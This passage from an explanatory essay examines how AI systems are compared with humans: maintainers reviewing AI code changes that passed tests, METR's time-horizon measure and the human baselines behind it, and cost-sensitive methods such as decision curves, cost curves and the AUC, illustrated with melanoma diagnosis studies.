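| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few new tests | 4 | 10 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting and similar errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other poor-quality code | 2 | 7 |

Four test-passing changes are too few for a firm conclusion. If half of all such changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable changes about 6% of the time. Some of the omissions may also be due to the instructions, which included running any formatting checks but did not mention the project's documentation.

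A change that isn't ready to merge can still save time. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the four changes that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers had taken. These were rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, but they suggest that counting the four changes as worthless would be as misleading as counting them as finished.

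### Maintainers also rejected human code

The 2025 review had no human comparison. METR (2026) added one in a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which changes were human-written.

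The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, although all of them passed the tests. Without this figure, readers might blame the AI models for every rejection, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and the maintainers would accept its changes on 34%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. The gap between its test pass rate and its acceptance rate then shrinks from 26 percentage points to 10.

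The five models' acceptance rates averaged 35 points below their test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some conditions still favoured the human changes. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and the maintainers may have recognized some of the merged changes. But METR also helped the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four of the test-passing changes from 2025.

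The maintainers rejected some AI changes for poor style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. A team that needs a quick prototype might reasonably accept poor style. But no reasonable weighting would give full credit to a change that doesn't fix the problem, so some of the changes counted as passes in the models' test scores were real failures.

Tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI points out, developers write them to check one specific change. When METR's maintainers looked at 31 AI changes for 27 problems that had failed the tests, they found a valid change for only one problem. METR hadn't chosen the changes at random, but overly strict tests don't seem to have rejected many valid changes here.

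The gap is smaller in everyday merge rates. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, a 2025 study of changes meant to make programs faster, found that projects merged 57% of those written by AI agents and 65% of those written by people. But among merged changes, the median time to merge was under two minutes for AI and 2.65 hours for people. Many people had probably checked the AI's work before submitting it, or merged it with little review, so the two rates may reflect different standards.

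### Time horizons and the people who set them

Human work also sets the scale for METR's best-known measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The model itself usually works much faster. The researchers timed people on a range of tasks, ran each model on the same tasks about eight times, and fitted the curve

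probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

For all but the shortest tasks, the human times came mainly from contractors, whom METR calls baseliners. They were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others, so they had little reason to polish their code beyond what the score required.

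The pay also gave contractors a reason to quit when they were stuck, because they could often earn more by guessing or giving up and moving to another task. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures, partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or interruptions. They then took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a few very slow ones than an ordinary average does.

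Dropping people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, it counts as a two-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

The baseliners' own horizon, measured the same way, was only about 1.5 hours, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the incentives made this figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing models with this imperfect human record is still better than using a fixed 50% target, because people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. The comparison is reasonable in principle, but with these baseliners it would credit models for beating people who had a financial reason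 to give up.

### How slower humans lengthen the horizon

If people took m times as long on every task as the score required, the models' successes and failures would be the same, but every t in the formula would be m times as large, and so would the fitted h. For example, if careful people took 1.5 times as long as necessary, a reported horizon of 60 minutes would correspond to 40 minutes of work at the standard the tests check.

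Unfamiliarity with the code can affect completion time much more than care does. Kwa and colleagues gave baseliners real problems from one of METR's own projects. A maintainer made three of the fixes in five minutes each, while baseliners took 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a baseliner 113, and the baseliner's version still wasn't ready to merge. The baseliners were roughly 5 to 18 times slower, so a one-hour horizon based on their times would be only 3 to 12 minutes if based on a maintainer's.

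Those ratios come from four problems and shouldn't apply to METR's main tasks, which need much less background knowledge. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its human times are probably longer than an expert would need for similar work in a familiar job. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

Random error in the human times also affects the horizons. METR (2026), analyzing the metric's assumptions, estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of the true length. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, and correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though any reduction from 0 to 60% is plausible. Counting failed attempts would raise the horizons, so it isn't clear whether the published figures are too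 high or too low, even for people new to the code.

### Requiring 80% or 99% reliability

As with guessing on a test, a 50% success rate is enough only if a failure does less harm than a success does good. An 80% success rate is enough if a failure does less than four times as much harm as a success does good, and a 99% rate is enough if it does less than 99 times as much.

To find the horizon at reliability p, solve the curve for t:

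t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. That range determines β, which the formula uses to give horizons at other levels of reliability. The table starts from a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Reliability | If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one | If it is a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 3.2 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
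| 99% | 36 seconds | 9 seconds |

Epoch AI calculates that a one-hour horizon shrinks to less than a minute if the required success rate is 99%, but calls this a naive extrapolation. METR (2026) explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would succeed only 98% of the time, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

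The curve can also produce odd results at lower levels of reliability. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, although its performance was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply, which moved its midpoint to shorter tasks.

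An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help with only some of the failures. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignore how much difficulty varies. METR's own analysis suggests a correction in the opposite direction, because fitting other reasonable curves raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

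How reliable a model needs to be depends largely on how easily its users can spot a failure. In the test on METR's own project, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each attempt. If a model fixed a 20-minute problem half the time, a maintainer would review an average of two attempts for each good fix, which would take about seven minutes. But if nobody would notice a failure until it damaged customers' data, a 50% horizon would be of little use.

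### Why the trend may still be right

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon. If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon also doubles, but the doubling time doesn't change. Starting from the horizon of OpenAI's o1, they calculated that halving all horizons would delay a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

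A bias that grows with task length would affect the trend, but only slightly if the growth is moderate. Suppose people wasted no time on one-minute tasks but took 50% too long on eight-hour ones, with the ratio of time taken to time needed growing by the same factor each time the task length doubled. A true doubling time of seven months would then be measured as about 6.6 months. ErnestScribbler reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although an error the size of the usual difference between people could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

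However, a steady doubling of human time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The horizon could also grow at a different rate when maintainers judge the work. Using SWE-bench Verified's own estimates of human time, METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers. If that gap stayed the same and horizons doubled every seven months, acceptance by maintainers would lag behind test results by about a year and a half. But METR couldn't tell whether the gap was constant, and the benchmark's task lengths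 vary too little to give precise horizons.

Researchers can rerun tests quickly on every new model, which they can't do with maintainers' reviews, and test results don't depend on who is reviewing. On METR's own project, different maintainers' scores for the same work had correlations of 88% to 91%, but contractors' scores had correlations of only 50% to 60%. A study that replaced tests with contractors' reviews could therefore measure a more relevant kind of quality but rank models less reliably.

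### Models in late 2026

The leading models have become too capable for METR's older tasks to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. METR (2026) released an expanded set of tasks in January, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

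In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful. The result on evaluations is hard to interpret without knowing how many human designs the same staff would have found useful.

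It is unclear whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgement has narrowed. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, which would mean the gap is widening. But the difference could be due to chance, and it fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

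The reasons for rejection became less serious. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often and had more changes rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. Maintainers do not seem to have done a similar review of models released in 2026.

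## Methods for comparing experts and AI under stated error costs

In most studies comparing experts with AI, readers have to work out how each side weighed its errors. Researchers can avoid this by holding one error rate equal and comparing the other, or by showing which side does better for each relative weight a reader might give the two kinds of error.

### Matching one error rate

In several of the melanoma studies, researchers set the AI's threshold to match the dermatologists' sensitivity and then compared specificity. They can also match specificity and compare sensitivity. Both methods require a score from the AI for every case, but no cost ratio. The result shows who is more skilled at the experts' own operating point, but not whether that point suits the patients. If the dermatologists remove far too many moles, an AI matched to them will also recommend removing too many.

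Researchers should choose the threshold on separate cases, as a hospital would have to. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, which tested ADAE, the melanoma algorithm that Heinlein and colleagues tested in Germany. Before the study began, Marchetti's team set the threshold at the score where ADAE caught 95% of the melanomas in the test images from an earlier contest. Eleven dermatologists then enrolled 435 patients with 603 lesions that they had already decided to biopsy, and 95 of the lesions were melanomas.

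At the preset threshold, ADAE caught 92 of the 95 melanomas, or 96.8% (95% confidence interval 91.1% to 98.9%), so its sensitivity remained high. ADAE cleared only 190 of the other 508 lesions (37.4%). *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of the field, points out that a clinic that biopsied every flagged lesion would act on a great many false alarms.

ADAE's results also varied with whose patients it assessed. Among the five dermatologists who enrolled the most lesions, its sensitivity ranged from 89% to 100% and its specificity from 0% to 45%. One of them enrolled 27 lesions that were not melanomas, and ADAE flagged all 27. A threshold that matches the experts at one clinic may therefore be far from matching those at another.

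Matching the AI's sensitivity or specificity to the experts' fails when the experts' value is extreme. The dermatologists in PROVE-AI had chosen to biopsy every lesion in the study, so their sensitivity was 100% and their specificity 0% by design. To match that sensitivity, the researchers would have had to lower ADAE's threshold to the score of a single melanoma, the one with the lowest score.

### Expected cost and the break-even ratio

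With a stated cost ratio r and prevalence π, researchers can calculate an expected cost per case. If a false alarm costs 1, it is

r × π × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

The side with the lower error cost performs better at the chosen cost ratio r, whether or not the two sides used similar thresholds. But someone who disagrees with the chosen r has no reason to accept the result. When the ratio is in dispute, it is more useful to report the break-even ratio, at which both sides have equal error costs, and let readers decide whether their own ratio is above or below it.

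In PROVE-AI, the dermatologists looked at ADAE's score before the biopsy result was known and recorded what they would do if they could change their decisions. The table compares those answers and ADAE's own classifications with a policy of biopsying everything.

| | Melanomas left without a biopsy (of 95) | Other lesions spared a biopsy (of 508) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE at its preset threshold | 3 | 190 | 63 |
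| Dermatologists after seeing ADAE's score | 4 | 171 | 43 |

Following ADAE would be better than biopsying everything for anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is less than 63 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This break-even ratio is very uncertain because there were so few misses. The confidence interval for sensitivity alone would allow a ratio from about 22 to 180. Researchers who report a break-even ratio should give its range too.

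ADAE alone did slightly better than the dermatologists on both types of error, so no cost ratio would favour their revised decisions. However, they missed only one more melanoma than ADAE, and they had options beyond yes or no. They would have sent 116 of the 175 lesions they spared for monitoring or another non-invasive test, including two of the four melanomas.

### Net benefit and decision curves

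Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), proposed a measure that is now common in medical research. For a group of n people and a decision threshold t, the net benefit is

TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The factor t/(1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, which equals 1/r. At a threshold of 1/11, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so each false alarm cancels a tenth of a true positive.

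Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to a wine importer's profit. Cancers found are the income, unnecessary biopsies are the spending, and the threshold is the exchange rate. They suggest that a doctor find her threshold by asking how many biopsies she would do at most to find one cancer. If her answer is 10, her threshold is 10%, and she is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

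For the 1,000 lesions with 50 cancers, the net benefit at a threshold of 1/11 is 0.029 for the cost-minimizer, 0.015 for the error-minimizer and −0.045 for flagging every lesion. Clearing every lesion has a net benefit of zero at any threshold. A net benefit of 0.029 is equivalent to finding 29 cancers in 1,000 lesions with no false alarms. Net benefit equals prevalence − (expected cost / r), so at any one threshold it ranks decision-makers in the same order as expected cost does.

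A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) includes tests that give only a yes or no by entering each yes as a probability of 1 and each no as a probability of 0. The same method works for a doctor's decisions. Her numbers of true and false positives stay the same along the curve, and only the weight given to each false positive changes. The table shows net benefit per 1,000 lesions for the two doctors and for an AI that is exactly as skilled but resets its threshold in every row.

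| Threshold (cost ratio) | Cost-minimizer | Error-minimizer | Flag every lesion | Equally skilled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (99) | 36.7 | 15.9 | 40.4 | 44.2 |
| 5% (19) | 32.9 | 15.6 | 0 | 34.1 |
| 9.1% (10) | 28.7 | 15.3 | −45 | 28.7 |
| 20% (4) | 15.4 | 14.3 | −187.5 | 20.4 |
| 50% (1) | −51.0 | 9.5 | −900 | 9.5 |

The AI is never behind either doctor, and it leads both at thresholds of 1%, 5% and 20%, although it is no more skilled. It leads because its decisions are adjusted to the threshold in each row, while each doctor made her decisions with a single threshold in mind. The comparison is therefore fair to a doctor only near the threshold she used. To compare her with an AI across the whole curve, researchers also need her probability estimates.

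Marchetti and colleagues drew a decision curve for PROVE-AI over thresholds from 2% to 20%. At 5%, the dermatologists' revised decisions were equivalent to avoiding about 15 to 20 unnecessary biopsies per 100 lesions without missing a melanoma. The researchers conclude that these decisions were at least as good as biopsying every lesion at thresholds of 2% and above. By the counts in the table above, the yes-or-no decisions break even slightly higher, at about 2.3%.

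Net benefit also depends on prevalence, so a figure from a test set with extra cancers is misleading for a clinic. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts the method to studies in which researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include. Correcting for prevalence can reverse a result. In the 2016 melanoma contest, where half the 100 lesions were melanomas, the dermatologists' biopsy decisions have a net benefit of 0.42 at a threshold of 1/11, compared with 0.26 for the winning algorithm's. With the same sensitivities and specificities at 5% prevalence, the algorithm would have 0.018 and the dermatologists −0.006, slightly worse than clearing everyone. The dermatologists' figure is too low for a real clinic, since the contest left out most of the easy benign lesions.

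An AI can have a high AUC and still do badly on a decision curve if its probabilities are wrong. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by ten. The ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

According to the same guide, statistical significance matters little when choosing between two options. In its example, someone hurrying home can take a bus route that averages 30 minutes or one that averages 35, and should take the faster one even if the difference is not significant. That is sensible advice for a hospital that has to pick one system today. But a researcher who tests an AI against a handful of dermatologists needs a confidence interval to support the claim that it outperforms dermatologists in general.

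### Cost curves

A decision curve holds prevalence fixed. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, put prevalence and the cost ratio on a single axis:

x = rπ / (rπ + 1 − π).

The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of what it would cost to get every case wrong, which works out to

(1 − sensitivity) × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

A single operating point plots as a straight line, so a doctor who answers only yes or no has only one line. An AI has a line for every threshold, and its cost curve follows the lowest line at each point.

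The cost-minimizer's and error-minimizer's lines cross at x = 1/6. This corresponds to a break-even ratio of 3.8 at 5% prevalence, about 20 at 1%, and 0.2 at 50%. A clinic with a different prevalence can therefore work out its own break-even ratio from the published graph, provided that sensitivity and specificity would be the same there.

Cost curves also show when a decision-maker does better than giving every case the same label. At 5% prevalence, the cost-minimizer's decisions are better than clearing everyone only if the ratio is above about 2.4, and better than flagging everyone only if it is below about 70. Researchers can easily overlook such limits. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published experiment on a sonar dataset and found that, at two of its four cost ratios, the classifiers did worse than a rule giving everything the same label.

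Like a decision curve, a cost curve makes a system with an adjustable threshold look better than it would in practice, because it assumes that users always pick the best threshold. It also gives only relative costs, so a hospital that wants to know how much harm or money is at stake has to supply those amounts itself.

### Hand's criticism of the AUC

Many researchers avoid choosing a cost ratio by reporting the AUC, which needs no threshold. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that the AUC still averages over cost ratios, and weights them differently for each system. For a given system, each cost ratio has a best threshold, so averaging the system's lowest achievable loss over many thresholds also averages over many cost ratios. If each threshold is weighted by how many people score near it, the result is a simple function of the AUC. Those weights depend on how the system's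 scores are distributed, so two systems compared by AUC are generally judged under different weightings of the cost ratios.

For a system with accurate probabilities, the weight on each decision threshold is the share of people to whom the system gives about that probability. The table shows these weights for two systems that judge the 1,000 lesions, one with a d′ of 2 and one with a d′ of 1.

| Decision threshold | Cost ratio | Weight in the AUC, d′ of 2 | Weight in the AUC, d′ of 1 |
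|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Above 99 | 54% | 12% |
| 1% to 5% | 19 to 99 | 26% | 55% |
| 5% to 20% | 4 to 19 | 13% | 30% |
| Above 20% | Below 4 | 7% | 3% |

More than half of the first system's AUC, but about an eighth of the second's, depends on how well the system would serve someone who thinks a miss is over 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The patients are the same in both cases, so a missed cancer does the same harm. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

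Hand proposed the H measure, which averages over the same distribution of costs for every system. Users can supply their own distribution, and the default centres on equal costs. The default is a poor choice for cancer because it puts only about 2% of its weight on cost ratios above ten to one. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later revised the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012).

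Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold. They instead suppose that a user picks a person at random and uses that person's score as the threshold, with all cost proportions equally likely. If prevalence and costs vary together in this way, the expected loss is

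(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4,

which has the same form for every system. The AUC is then coherent, but the user in this story is strange. Even a perfect system would have a loss of 1/4, because its user keeps setting the threshold in the wrong place. Flach and colleagues are right that real thresholds are often poor, though hospitals don't choose them at random either.

They also point out that Hand's criticism doesn't affect the AUC as a measure of ranking. Others object to Hand's replacement, the H measure. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls its assumptions about costs arbitrary. That criticism is fair for the default cost distribution, but less so when doctors and patients have chosen the distribution.

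The dispute matters less than it might seem for comparisons with experts. An AUC is still useful evidence of how well someone ranks patients. But when two curves cross, an average over both sides of the crossing doesn't help a clinic that knows which side it is on.

### When costs or prevalence are uncertain

People who can't agree on one cost ratio can often agree on a range. Flores and colleagues adapt the Brier score to work with such a range. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It can also be read as an average cost over all decision thresholds from 0 to 100%, including many that no doctor would use.

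Their version covers only thresholds between two limits. It moves every prediction outside the limits to the nearer limit before calculating the score. If all the plausible thresholds are between 5% and 20%, for example, predictions of 40% and 90% both lead to treatment, so both are scored as 20%.

Flores and colleagues tried this on models that predict breast cancer, which doctors use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended risk thresholds include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. One model, adjusted during training for a threshold of 2%, had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of the other three. But over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, its score was 18% better than theirs. A developer who chose by the ordinary Brier score would have discarded the best model for this decision.

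Prevalence may also be uncertain, for instance when a developer doesn't know which clinics will use a system. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) hold the cost ratio fixed and average net benefit over a range of prevalences. They weight prevalences evenly on a log-odds scale, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000.

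At each prevalence, the method first corrects the system's probabilities. Suppose a system calls a lesion 50% likely to be cancer in a test set where half the lesions are cancers. In a clinic where 5% of lesions are cancers, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:19, and the corrected probability is 5%. This correction assumes that cancers look the same in the clinic as in the test set, and that benign lesions do too. It would be inaccurate if the only benign lesions in the test set were those suspicious enough for a biopsy.

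In an example with intensive care patients, a model that predicts deaths in hospital had a higher AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but its probabilities for African American patients were much less accurate, which the AUC alone would not have shown. The researchers caution that the public dataset has too few African American patients for general conclusions.

Both methods still require someone to judge where to set the limits. The formulas also become hard to interpret when both costs and prevalence are uncertain. Researchers can correct an AI's probabilities for a new prevalence, but not a doctor's yes-or-no answers. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists changed their thresholds far less than the change in prevalence called for.

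### Asking experts for probabilities

Researchers can use an expert's probability estimates to measure how well she ranks cases, and her decisions to find the threshold she applies. Having both lets them separate her skill from her priorities without assuming anything about the shape of her ROC curve. Mastrianni and colleagues note that people can distinguish different levels of likelihood.

PROVE-AI shows how it can help to ask experts for a probability as well as a decision. The dermatologists biopsied every lesion, so their decisions didn't show which lesions they found most suspicious. But before seeing ADAE's score, they also estimated the probability of melanoma. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.857 for ADAE, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.007). ADAE therefore ranked these lesions better, and the dermatologists' caution can't explain the difference.

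At least a quarter of the dermatologists' estimates were 5% or lower, and they biopsied those lesions anyway. A dermatologist who believed her own estimate and cared only about melanoma would biopsy such a lesion only if she thought a miss was at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

But the dermatologists overestimated the probability of melanoma on average. Their mean estimate was 20%, while 16% of the lesions were melanomas. After they saw ADAE's score, their AUC rose to 0.816, but their mean estimate also rose, to 24%. Researchers could offer practice with feedback before the test. They should also ask for the ordinary yes-or-no decision separately, since applying a threshold to poor estimates may give worse results than the doctor's own judgement.

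### Telling experts the rule and paying by it

An expert who doesn't know how researchers will score her will probably fall back on her habits from work. A fairer study of melanoma would tell dermatologists that a missed melanoma counts as much as ten unnecessary biopsies and that about 5% of the lesions are melanomas. A dermatologist who then recommends a biopsy only when she thinks the chance of melanoma is at least 50% has made a mistake by the rules of the test. The AI's developers need the same information so that they can set its threshold accordingly.

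Payment should follow the same rule. Suppose each dermatologist starts with a fixed sum and loses $10 for each miss and $1 for each false alarm. On 100 lesions like those in the invented example, a dermatologist who minimizes cost would lose about $21 on average, and one who minimizes the number of errors would lose about $35. The scientists who took LitQA2 lost nothing for a wrong answer, so their payment rewarded guessing.

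Probabilities need a payment rule that rewards honesty. One option is to pay 1 − (y − q)² dollars, where q is the probability the expert reports and y is 1 if the lesion is a melanoma and 0 if it isn't. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected payment is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

Her expected payment is highest when q = p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. But the incentive is weak. Reporting q instead of p costs her (p − q)² on average, so if she believes 5% and reports 15%, she loses an average of one cent. For melanoma, that small error could move her report across the decision threshold. Researchers could strengthen the incentive by paying more per lesion or by using a logarithmic rule, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

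Giving experts a stated scoring rule makes the test less like the clinic. A dermatologist working to a points system may make choices she would never make with a patient, so a good score shows her ability but may be a poor guide to her usual practice. Researchers could have each expert judge one set of cases as she normally would and a comparable set under the stated rule. If her total error cost is much lower under the rule, her usual priorities or habits explain much of her score on the first set. If it hardly changes and the AI is still ahead, lower skill is the more likely explanation for the gap.

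Researchers can't ethically tell doctors to treat real patients by a rule that might not suit them. PROVE-AI dealt with this by questioning dermatologists in the clinic but biopsying every lesion regardless of their answers. This protected the patients and gave every lesion a confirmed diagnosis. But the dermatologists knew that a patient would have a biopsy even if they chose to skip it, which may have made them more willing to skip it.

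### Harms that don't fit one number

Some people object that a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are too different to measure on one scale. PROVE-AI left 22 basal and squamous cell cancers out of its decision curve because they didn't fit its scale. A biopsy of one is neither a wasted procedure nor equivalent to finding a melanoma. A reward table like the one Barata and colleagues used could give these cancers their own values, but each added diagnosis means more numbers for people to disagree about.

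All four melanomas that the dermatologists would not have biopsied after seeing ADAE's score were invasive, while they would still have biopsied all 49 in situ melanomas. Counting every melanoma equally understates how serious those four misses were.

The total cost of errors also doesn't show which patients they affect. ADAE flagged 76% of the lesions that were not melanomas in patients aged 65 or over, and 54% in younger patients. Two systems with the same total cost could distribute unnecessary biopsies very differently, so researchers should report results for each group as well.

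Patients may also disagree about the harms themselves. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where men may agree on how much they value survival but not on how bad living with the side effects of treatment would be. A single ratio would be wrong for many of them. In criminal justice, the objection extends to any ratio, because many people think that imprisoning an innocent person violates a right and that no number of prevented crimes makes up for it.

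A decision can imply a ratio of error costs even when the person making it refuses to name one. A doctor who skips some biopsies accepts a small risk of missing a cancer, and so does a regulator who requires 95% sensitivity instead of 100%. But people can reasonably reject the ratio their past decisions imply, especially if they never thought of those decisions as trade-offs. Researchers can respect that by publishing the number of each kind of error, separated by seriousness where possible, before combining the counts.
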